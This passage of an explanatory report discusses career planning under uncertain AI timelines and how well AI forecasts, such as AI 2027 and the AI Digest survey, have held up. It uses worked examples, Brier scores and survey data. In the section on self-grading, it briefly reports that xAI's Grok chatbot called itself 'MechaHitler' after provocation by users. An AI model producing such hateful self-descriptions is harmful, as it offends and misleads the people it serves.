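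Ord himself raises the serious objection that each person's work on AI safety and governance may be worth more today, because fewer people do it now than probably will later. In some cases, he thinks, this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Another problem is that a group can plan for a wide range of dates more easily than one person can. A foundation can fund ten quick projects and ten slow ones, but a researcher who commits to a ten-year project loses five years of work if AI overtakes it in year five, even if the foundation's other projects succeed.

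### Advice for people who want a secure living

For people who mainly want a good job, Todd recommends skills that AI can't fully automate or that make AI more useful. He also favours work that people would buy much more of if it became cheaper, such as health care or software. By contrast, people wouldn't file more tax returns if the price fell. He also expects demand for jobs in which customers value a human, such as caregiving.

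Todd's main example is radiology. Employment of radiologists has risen despite long-standing predictions that AI would replace them, and he puts their average pay in the United States at about $500,000. He attributes this to radiologists spending only about a third of their time analysing images. If AI halved that time, a radiologist would save a sixth of her day and could handle 20% more patients. A hospital might well hire more radiologists at that level of productivity.

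However, a partly automated job can still decline later, as another of Todd's examples shows. Cash machines halved the staff needed in each bank branch. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for 20 years before falling when customers started banking on their phones. Todd therefore advises people to keep moving to whatever skills are most valuable at the time. This is probably easier for a 25-year-old than for a 50-year-old with a mortgage.

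Other advisers favour physical work. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that trades and field-based jobs are hard to automate because robots still struggle in unpredictable surroundings. Todd agrees that this strengthens the case for a trade, but only for someone already undecided between a trade and university. He advises people who could become consultants against becoming plumbers, because consultants start from much higher pay.

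Some invented figures show how long that head start could last. If a consultant earns $80,000 and her pay falls by 3% a year, while a plumber earns $50,000 and his pay rises by 2% a year, the plumber's salary overtakes the consultant's after a little over nine years, and his total earnings catch up after about 20. This supports Todd's view if the student can get the consulting job. If firms have stopped hiring beginners, the salaries of consultants who already have jobs are a poor guide to what the student would earn.

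### A long path and a short one

In a simple example, a student chooses between two paths. The long path takes six years of training and then yields 10 units a year, which could stand for income or useful work. The short path takes one year of training and then yields 6 units a year. AI disrupts both paths after 4, 10 or 25 years, and neither yields anything after that.

| AI disrupts the work after | Long path | Short path |
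|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0 | 18 |
| 10 years | 40 | 54 |
| 25 years | 190 | 144 |

If the three dates are equally likely, the long path is better, averaging 76.7 units against 72 for the short path. But if she gives the early date a 50% chance, the middle one 30% and the late one 20%, the short path is better, averaging 54 units against 50. Both paths yield 75 units if disruption comes at 13.5 years.

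Under minimax regret, the student chooses the path with the smallest worst-case shortfall, which is the long path. It falls short of the short path by at most 18 units, while the short path can fall short by 46. This result depends on the latest date in the table. If the student thought that disruption would come within 15 years at most, the long path would lead by only 6 units in the latest case (90 to 84), and the student would choose the short path instead.

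The example also assumes that years of training yield nothing. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* calls this view of a doctorate "badly wrong", because doctoral students do research and are more like junior researchers than pupils. Under the 50%, 30% and 20% probabilities, the long path overtakes the short one if each year of its training yields more than 0.8 units. Many other courses charge fees, and if these cost one unit a year on both paths, the short path's lead grows from 4 units to 8.

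Work may also keep some of its value after AI disrupts it. In the next table, every case covers 25 years, the student finishes her training even if disruption comes first, and the probabilities are still 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Share of yearly yield left after disruption | Long path | Short path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 54 |
| 8% | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| 25% | 85 | 76.5 |
| 50% | 120 | 99 |

The long path wins if the work keeps more than 8% of its value after the disruption, because that is a share of 10 units instead of 6. But the two paths might not keep the same share. Suppose the long path trains her for legal research and the short one for care work. If care work kept 25% of its value and legal research kept none, the short path would win by 76.5 to 50. The student therefore learns more by asking what work she could still do after the disruption than by refining her estimate of its date.

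Her dates should also refer to the job, not to AGI. According to Qureshi, wages in Epoch AI's economic model rise tenfold even after full AGI, then crash years later once the economy has fully adopted the technology. This is only a model, but it shows that a job need not lose its value in four years even if AGI is forecast to arrive by then.

### What economists expect for different occupations

Karger and colleagues asked their survey respondents how the American labour force would be divided among broad groups of jobs. The table gives the economists' median forecasts.

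| Share of the labour force | 2025 | 2050, expected | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and service workers | 46% | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| White-collar workers | 20.4% | 22.0% | 20% |
| Blue-collar workers | 13% | 11.0% | 8.0% |

The forecasts for blue-collar work cast doubt on the advice to learn a trade. Economists expect its share of employment to shrink even without rapid AI progress, and to shrink more with it. The rapid scenario includes capable robots, so a trade would offer less protection than it would if AI were confined to computers. But the forecasts group skilled trades with industrial jobs, so they don't show whether electricians would do as badly as assembly workers.

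These shares also don't show changes in the number of jobs. Economists expect the labour force to shrink under rapid progress, from 62.6% of adults to 55%. White-collar workers would therefore fall from about 12.8% of adults to 11%, although their share of the labour force would hardly change. Blue-collar workers would fall from about 8% to 4.4% of adults.

The other groups disagreed with the economists on some points. Under rapid progress, the superforecasters expected the white-collar share to fall to 16% by 2050, and the AI experts expected 18%. The general public expected care and service work to shrink to 42%, while the economists expected it to grow.

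The survey also covered 43 narrower occupational groups. Each respondent saw ten, ranked them by how much they expected employment to change between 2025 and 2030, and marked which they expected to grow. Economists were most optimistic about personal care, personal services, health professionals and the armed forces, and most pessimistic about clerks, machine operators and assemblers. They were slightly more pessimistic about most groups when they assumed rapid progress, but the ranking did not change significantly.

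This stability gives a student only thin evidence that care work is a robust option. Each of the 69 economists judged ten groups, so only about 16 would have judged any one group. The results also show how many of them expected growth but not how much, and they do not cover pay, which can stay low even as a job becomes more common.

The economists' answers had no visible relationship to Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure scores. Besides AI, the economists may have considered other causes of growth, such as ageing populations. A student who chooses a job by its exposure score could therefore choose quite differently from one who uses the economists' forecasts.

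### From an occupation to one person

The same occupation forecast can mean different things for current workers and applicants. As in the insurer's claims department, a hiring freeze can spare current workers at the expense of applicants. If an occupation shrinks from 1,000 workers to 900 in five years, during which 150 retire, employers will hire 50 people instead of the 150 they would need to stay the same size, so applicants will find a third as many openings.

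Seniority matters for this reason, and recent American evidence is consistent with that. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports that the employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs had grown to 19% by June 2026. Even so, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect 11% unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 in 2030 under rapid progress, only two percentage points higher than under slow progress. If they are right, most young people who look for work will still find it, though perhaps not in the job they trained for.

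Two people with the same job title can also do very different tasks. The average radiologist spends a third of her time reading scans, but one who works from home might spend 90%. If AI halved the time that reading takes, the first could do 20% more work and the second 82% more. A hospital would need a much larger increase in patients to keep all of its home-based radiologists busy.

Employers differ in how they use such gains. In Todd's example, a marketer would cost $50,000 a year and bring in $30,000 of revenue, so no firm would hire her. If AI raises the revenue she brings in to $60,000, hiring her becomes worthwhile. A firm that prepares tax returns for a fixed set of clients would be more likely to cut staff. Before accepting a job, an applicant can ask whether the firm has more customers than it can serve and how many trainees it has promoted in recent years.

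How an employer trains beginners may matter too. Hindustan Times' *Youngsters are AI-proofing their future careers* cites research suggesting that working from home has so far hurt graduates more than AI has. Managers who work remotely find it harder to supervise beginners, so they prefer experienced staff. On this evidence, a beginner in an exposed occupation could improve her chances by choosing an employer whose staff work in person.

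National forecasts are a weak guide to particular places. A claims handler in a town with one large insurer depends on that firm's decisions, while one in a big city can apply to several. Care work may be a safe choice where the population is ageing and the government pays for care, but a poor one where public budgets are shrinking. The survey only has forecasts for the United States as a whole, so any regional adjustment has to be based on reasoning like this.

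Licences may also protect some jobs from automation. The Lowy Institute argues that strict rules in medicine, aviation, law and engineering slow automation because mistakes there have serious consequences. These rules seem likely to protect the person who signs a document, but not necessarily the people who prepare it. A law firm could keep its partners and stop hiring trainees without breaking any rule. A licence also usually requires long training, so pursuing one is a bet that disruption will come late. A government can also change the rules while a student is still qualifying.

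### When many people follow the same advice

Some students are already choosing different subjects because of AI. Good Times' *AI and Career Choices* cites an autumn 2025 survey of 3,800 American undergraduates, in which 16% had changed their main subject because of worries about AI and 47% had considered it. The Hindustan Times reports that enrolment in American computer science degrees has fallen 18% in two years. In Britain, applications to study engineering rose 16% in a year, while those for languages fell 5%.

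Some are moving into teaching and the trades. Yoder describes Keon Davis, who studied marketing and watched AI take over tasks he had done as an intern. He became a primary school teacher through Teach for America, a programme that recruits graduates to teach. Its enrolment rose by 43% between 2022 and 2025. The number of American apprentices aged 24 or younger rose by 20% between 2022 and 2024. AI is only one possible reason for these increases, and the apprenticeship figures cover a period when chatbots were still new.

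Career advice may stop being good if enough people follow it. In an invented region, employers need 1,000 new electricians a year and colleges train 900, so nearly every trainee finds work. If 20% more people train, 1,080 compete for 1,000 jobs and employers can offer lower wages. The advice still holds if demand grows as well. Yoder notes that data centre and housing construction and a wave of retirements are increasing the need for skilled tradespeople.

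The reverse can happen in a subject that students avoid. If the number of computer science graduates falls by 18% and employers cut junior hiring by only 10%, each graduate has a better chance of a job. New graduates would still compete with earlier graduates who are out of work. Enrolment figures can't show how crowding affects wages, so the argument about wages relies on ordinary supply and demand. A student can at least compare the number of trainees and vacancies in her area before she commits.

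Young people have sometimes anticipated the effects of new technology well. According to the Hindustan Times, the number of young Americans who took up driving horse teams fell by a third in the 1910s, well before employment in the occupation collapsed in the 1920s. But historians are more likely to study occupations that did collapse than ones that young people abandoned too soon. The same article also mentions teenagers in the 2010s who followed the advice to "learn to code" before AI became very good at coding.

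### Keeping other options open

A person who can't tell which scenario is coming can look for choices she can reverse. In the worked example, the student might pick a course she can leave after two years with a qualification for the short path's job. If by then she can tell that disruption will come in year four, she leaves and earns 12 units instead of none. This option raises the long path's expected yield from 50 units to 56, which beats the short path's 54.

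The exit helps only if she recognises the danger in time. She could decide in advance to review her plan before paying the third year's fees, and to check how many graduates of her course found related work in the past year. Leaving also has drawbacks not covered in the example. For instance, a student whose grant covers only one course may not be able to start another.

Todd recommends "ABZ" planning, which SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) describes as a framework for deep uncertainty. Plan A is the preferred career, plan B is a nearby alternative, and plan Z is a temporary fallback if both fail. For Davis, marketing might have been plan A and teaching plan B. The framework is sensible, but the case for it is based on reasoning, and examples like Davis's can't show how often such plans work.

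Transferable skills could make plan B easier to reach, but it is hard to know in advance which skills will transfer, as the people who learned to code found out. Skill with AI tools is a popular choice. The Hindustan Times reports that more than 10% of British job advertisements mention AI, up from 2% in 2023. But 70% of people aged 16 to 24 across the OECD's member countries had used generative AI in the past three months, so being able to use a chatbot will hardly distinguish one applicant from another. The skills Todd lists as lasting are more demanding, but his list also rests mostly on reasoning about what will be hard for AI.

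Savings are useful in almost any scenario because they give a person time to retrain or look for work, but they take a long time to build up. A household that spends $3,000 a month and saves $300 a month needs five years to put aside six months' expenses. If disruption comes in four years, the household will have less than five months' expenses saved.

There is better evidence that financial and practical help after a job loss can work. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) of an American programme for workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. The support shortened unemployment by almost four months on average and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. But the help came from the government, so the study doesn't show that private savings would have the same effect. People who lose their jobs to AI might also find it harder to get similar work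 if many employers adopt AI at once.

Some people might buy shares in AI companies in case AI lowers their wages. Forethought notes that investing in today's leading AI companies is most valuable if AGI arrives soon, and that over a longer period their value could crash or competitors could overtake them. A bigger obstacle for most workers is the amount they would need to invest. At a return of 4% a year, replacing a $50,000 salary would take $1.25 million.

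Couples can also spread their risk by working in different fields. If two partners work in the same claims department and it has a 20% chance of closing, they have a 20% chance of both losing their jobs. If they work in unrelated fields, each with a 20% chance of job loss, the chance that both lose their jobs falls to 4%. The chance that at least one does rises from 20% to 36%, so they accept a higher risk of losing one income to lower the risk of losing both. A recession that affected both fields would weaken this protection, and a single parent can't use it.

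People who most need these protections are often least able to afford them. A student with family support can wait six years for the long path to pay off, but one who has to pay rent may need to take the short path even if she thinks the long one is better on average. A grant or a paid apprenticeship could change her choice even if her view of AI stayed the same.

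## How accurate have AI scenarios and forecasts been?

Most of the AI forecasts that can be checked so far looked only a year or two ahead. Over that range, many forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Those who expected fast progress predicted results on tests of AI ability fairly well, but were less accurate about politics and public opinion.

### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she was not necessarily wrong, because she also gave it a 30% chance of not happening. Graders therefore use scoring rules, which compare probabilities with results. A common one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

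Brier score = Σ (probability of outcome *i* − result for outcome *i*)²

The result is 1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for each of the others. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists gave slow, moderate and rapid AI progress average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. If the moderate scenario turns out to match 2030 best, that forecast will score

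0.386² + (0.474 − 1)² + 0.140² ≈ 0.45

It will score about 0.62 if progress is slow and 1.11 if it is rapid. Someone who knew nothing and gave each scenario a one-third probability would score 0.67 in every case.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating her true belief. If she thinks there is a 70% chance of rain and says so, her expected score is 0.42. If she says 100%, it is 0.60, and if she says 50%, it is 0.50. A rule that added up the differences between forecast and outcome without squaring them would not be proper, because it would reward her for exaggerating. Her expected score would be 0.84 for an honest 70% and 0.60 for a false 100%.

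In general, if she believes the probabilities *p* and states the probabilities *q*,

expected score = Σ (*q* − *p*)² + 1 − Σ *p*²

Only the first sum depends on the probabilities she states, and it is zero when they match her beliefs. The rest comes from her uncertainty. For the economists it is 0.61, so even if their probabilities are exactly right, they can expect to do only slightly better than someone who knows nothing. A single result in 2030 will therefore be weak evidence of their skill. Graders need many questions to measure skill. They can then check, for example, whether forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

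### Why can't graders score a whole story?

The stated goal of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is predictive accuracy, so it is fair to grade the scenario as a forecast. But it is a story with dozens of claims, most of which have no probability attached. A grader could treat every claim as a 100% forecast, but then each added detail could only make the score worse. For example, a writer who named the month in which a government takes over an AI company would score worse than one who wrote only that "governments respond".

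The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025, each for the following twelve months. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Whether this is good depends on how hard the predictions were. A rate of 48% is impressive if well-informed people would have given each prediction a 20% chance, but poor if they would have given each one 80%.

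Graders cannot score a conditional forecast if its condition fails. The economists expect 3.3% growth in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. If progress is slow, there will be no figure for growth under rapid progress to compare with that forecast. Graders will be able to check only one of the economists' three conditional growth forecasts.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it down. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a slowdown is necessary. But if companies paused for a few months and AI reached a milestone a year late, the group and its critics could disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition had not been met.

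### How fast has reality moved compared with AI 2027?

The group measures how fast reality is moving through its scenario:

pace = months the scenario took to reach today's level ÷ months that have actually passed

If events take eight months from publication to reach the point the scenario predicted for month five, the pace is 5 ÷ 8, or about 63% of the predicted pace. The group calculates this separately for each measure, such as a test score or a company's revenue, and then combines the results.

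In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
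| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

(Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.)

The forecast for the software test was one of the least accurate. The best score was already 72% when the group made its forecast, and they expected it to rise by 13 points, but it rose by only 2.5. Computing power grew mostly as expected, although Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

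The length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time has grown at 104% of the predicted pace when METR's measurements are compared with a typical result from the group's 2025 timeline model. The figure is 66% when they are compared with the faulty graph the group had shared publicly. The first comparison is a better test of whether the model was sound, but the second is a fairer test of what the group told the public, since people who relied on the graph expected faster progress than they got.

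The overall figure also depends on how the group combines its results. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concern computing power, where actual progress stayed close to the predicted pace. A simple average of all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged the results within each category first, which gave a lower figure of 58% to 66%. They argue, reasonably, that computing power shouldn't count for almost half the grade, because they are mainly unsure what AI can do with a given amount of it.

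They use the pace to revise their dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then move the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. The method assumes that events will keep following the scenario at a steady fraction of its speed. This is uncertain because the early chapters extend existing trends, while the later ones depend on AI accelerating its own development.

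In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace looked more like 75%. In August the AI Futures Project estimated it at roughly 70% to 90%. AI had progressed in the meantime, but the group had also changed which predictions it counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on the software test, and some older predictions about computing power. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but part of the rise from 65% may therefore not reflect faster progress.

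### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The later dates in *AI 2027* depend heavily on "uplift", which is how many times faster people work with AI's help. In the February grading, AI's uplift to research was behind schedule, largely because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the story. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start.

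Suppose uplift in the scenario rises from 1.20 in April 2025 to 1.40 in December, and the group later decides that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.20. By December, actual uplift has only reached the scenario's starting value, so the pace is 0%. But it grew by 0.15, compared with 0.20 in the scenario, so the pace measured by growth is 75%. The first figure describes how far uplift is behind schedule, and the second is a better guide to how quickly it is growing.

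The group had guessed too high partly because nobody had measured well how much AI speeds up programmers. METR then ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers working on open-source software. According to Sarma and colleagues, the programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. A later METR study found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks this underestimates the speedup, because people who find AI useful were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it.

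Anthropic's surveys of its own staff give much higher numbers. The AI Futures Project cites a median coding uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and an average of 4 in April 2026. The two surveys used different samples and different kinds of average. METR's first trial is also a good reason to doubt programmers' reports of their own speed. Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

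In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Lifland's conclusion that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. That would mean reality took 19 months to reach a point that the scenario reaches in 24, or about 126% of the scenario's pace.

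Within nine months, the group's assessment of research speed went from well behind schedule to ahead of it. Some of this change probably reflects real progress, because the models of late 2026 were far better than those of 2025. But the two grades rest on different evidence, since the first used the group's own estimate of uplift and the second an outside estimate of one company's overall progress. Lifland's median date for an AI that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027, and METR's estimate was the group's main reason for expecting it so soon.

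The technology writer Ramez Naam reached a contrasting conclusion the same month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He found that at OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messy.

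Both assessments could be correct. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because it had published less detail than OpenAI. A laboratory whose staff divide projects into short tasks might also do research much faster with AI, even if the AI can't finish a long project by itself. Better data on AI's performance in long projects at several companies would show whether these factors explain the difference.

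### One year of forecasts, question by question

The AI Digest, which runs an annual forecasting survey, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column of the table compares the actual change with the change the median forecaster expected, so 100% is a perfect forecast.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ expected change |
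|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
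| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

Some respondents had seen newer results from OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the starting value for SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. Measured from that value, the actual gain was only 56% of the expected gain.

The two largest errors are in the last two rows, the only ones about AI's effects outside the laboratory. The revenue error arose partly because the survey gave an outdated starting value, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct value would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion. In the other row, forecasters expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public sooner than they did. The AI Futures Project made a similar mistake in its own forecasts and suspects that it chose a poor measure, since people can worry about AI without considering it the country's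 most important problem.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier scores are 0.32, 0.25 and 0.98. They average about 0.51, which is no better than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, about AI's ability to persuade people, had no result because OpenAI removed that category from its ratings.

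The AI Digest found most of its forecasters through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes superforecasters and other experts, was more cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with events. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion in July.

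In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and specialists did somewhat better. He thinks the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Progress they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

These misses are related. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did this would have forecast too low on nearly every benchmark, because the faster trend continued. A forecaster who assumed it would continue would have looked very skilled, but would have been badly wrong if it had stopped.

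It is hard to judge long-range forecasters by their short-range results. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of those who expect it late agree that AI will do well on tests but think test results are a poor guide to how well it can do real work. Accurate forecasts for 2025 would therefore not show whether they are right about 2040.

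### Were forecasts about society worse?

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the best-known AI forecasters have been much better at predicting technology than politics or culture. One of Nardo's examples is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that Kokotajlo published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that programs trained to continue a text would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then act as agents. His estimate of the amount of computation used in the largest training run of 2024 was also close.

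His predictions about society were less accurate. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifts people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological versions, such as one for Christians. The internet did not divide this way, and he has said he was largely wrong about propaganda and political persuasion. Propaganda did increase, but less than he had feared.

*AI 2027* follows the same pattern so far. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's leading AI developers together in mid-2026 and concentrates their computing power. Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing independently in December, and the AI Futures Project also counts the prediction as a miss. The scenario did well on a related technical claim, that Chinese AI would be about six months behind the best American models. The AI Futures Project now puts the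 gap at about seven months.

*Situational Awareness*, an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, is harder to grade. After one year, Nathan Delisle found that computing power and algorithms had improved at roughly the projected rate. AI revenue is growing so fast that a grade for that projection depends heavily on the month of the review. In a two-year review in March 2026, Jamie Harris put revenue at no more than about $60 billion a year, well short of the $100 billion Aschenbrenner had sketched. Four months later, on the figures Todd uses, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion.

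Aschenbrenner also expected open-source AI to fade while American companies kept a lasting lead. Open models have remained some months behind the best proprietary ones. A grader could mark this prediction wrong because open models are still widely used and improving, or right because they have not caught up. Many forecasts about society are also too loosely worded to grade clearly. In *AI 2027*, coding agents begin "to transform their professions" in mid-2025. The group called the passage fairly accurate and cited the revenue of one coding product, but it had never defined how much a profession must change to count as transformed.

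Forecasts about jobs and economic growth have mostly been correct, but they were easy to make. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on either by now, and it hasn't, at least in national totals. Employment usually changes little from one year to the next, so people who predict little change are usually right, whether or not they understand AI. Predicting when the totals will start to change will be harder. Most of the panel slightly underestimated the use of AI, expecting it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.

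Some predictions about technology also failed badly. The median forecast in a December 2024 survey of AI researchers was that AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at only 7%. If mathematicians confirm the proof, his Brier score for that question will be 1.73, where the worst possible score is 2.

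The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Nardo's. Forecasters have done best with quantities that were already following a steady trend, such as computing power and many test scores. Even then they can be wrong by a factor of two, as they were with revenue. They have done worse with single events, such as a mathematical discovery or a decision in Beijing, and more of the important questions about society concern single events than steady trends.

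### Who does the grading?

Most of these grades come from people with an interest in the result. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, Todd graded his own forecasts, and the State of AI Report grades its own predictions. The AI Futures Project also helped with Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey, and many of the survey's questions reflected that group's ideas about which developments matter.

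Forecasters who grade their own predictions can be honest and still make choices that favour themselves. For example, the group predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Then Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo listed this as a possible counterexample, but noted that a footnote limited the prediction to behaviour that users had not encouraged. Users had partly provoked Grok, so either verdict is defensible, but an independent grader would have had less reason to prefer one.

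There are also signs that the group graded itself fairly. It published every quantitative prediction in a spreadsheet, preferred the lower of two overall figures, and counted its mistake about uplift in full. Readers can redo the calculation with other weights, which few forecasters make possible. Forecasters who never publish a grade deserve more suspicion than this group.

The tests used to grade forecasts may not be independent. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 results. This weakens FrontierMath as a check on forecasts of what OpenAI's models can do, though it doesn't prove that any score was inflated. The RAND team want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose future they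 predict.

People also remember successful forecasts better than failed ones. If 200 people each publish a story with five predictions, and each prediction has a 50% chance of coming true by luck, on average about six people will get all five right, and readers will still be discussing those six stories five years later. *What 2026 Looks Like* is famous partly because so much of it came true, so its record exaggerates how accurate such stories usually are. Kokotajlo's second scenario is better evidence of his skill, because people were already watching him when he published it. It has been less accurate than its title suggests, but more accurate than most forecasts from the same year.

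Long-range AI forecasts have hardly any track record. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, in a study cited by Sarma and colleagues, and found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, because researchers do not agree that it has arrived. The RAND team warn that good calibration on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. They also know of no evidence on whether to trust AI researchers' knowledge of the subject over superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

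Forecasters also revise their estimates. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI back to around 2030, and by November 2026 his group expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but someone who has named several dates can later point to whichever came closest. Tournament organisers avoid this by scoring the forecast a person held on each day and averaging the scores, so a forecaster who was right early scores better than one who was right only at the end.

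### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can help make itself come true. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a regular rate. Sarma and colleagues describe how chip companies turned this observation into a shared plan. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match that rate. Forecasts of powerful AI may work in the same way if they persuade investors to pay for data centres and talented people to join AI companies. Forecasts of test scores are especially open to this effect, because developers train their models to do well on closely watched tests.

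A warning can lead people to prevent the event it predicts, which makes the forecast look wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a major AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals a 40% chance within a year. The government pays for better defences, which reduce the chance to 10%, and no attack occurs. Her Brier score is 0.32, while a colleague who said 10% scores 0.02. She looks like the worse forecaster, although her estimate may have been right when she made it and her warning may have prevented the attack. If forecasters cared only about their scores, they would have to guess how people would react to their warnings, or give the warnings in private.

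This could happen to *AI 2027* and its successors. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project was calling for companies to pause or slow development of the most advanced AI, and for an international agreement to follow. If governments listened, AI would reach the group's milestones later than forecast, and critics could cite the delay as evidence that the danger was never real.

Forecasters can protect themselves by making two conditional forecasts, one assuming that the government acts on the warning and one assuming that it does not. But only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored. If the government acts, nobody can score the forecast of what would have happened otherwise, even though that forecast may be the reason the government acted.

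## Does thinking through scenarios improve judgement?

Scenario planners hope to reduce overconfidence by having people consider several futures, which should make them less sure of the one they expected. But psychologists have found that a detailed story leading to an event can seem more likely than the event alone, and that both experts and beginners make this mistake.

### Why does a detailed story seem more likely?

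The best-known example is about an invented woman named Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her to students as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate of 31 who had cared about social justice and marched against nuclear power. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer. It cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For any two events A and B,

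P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

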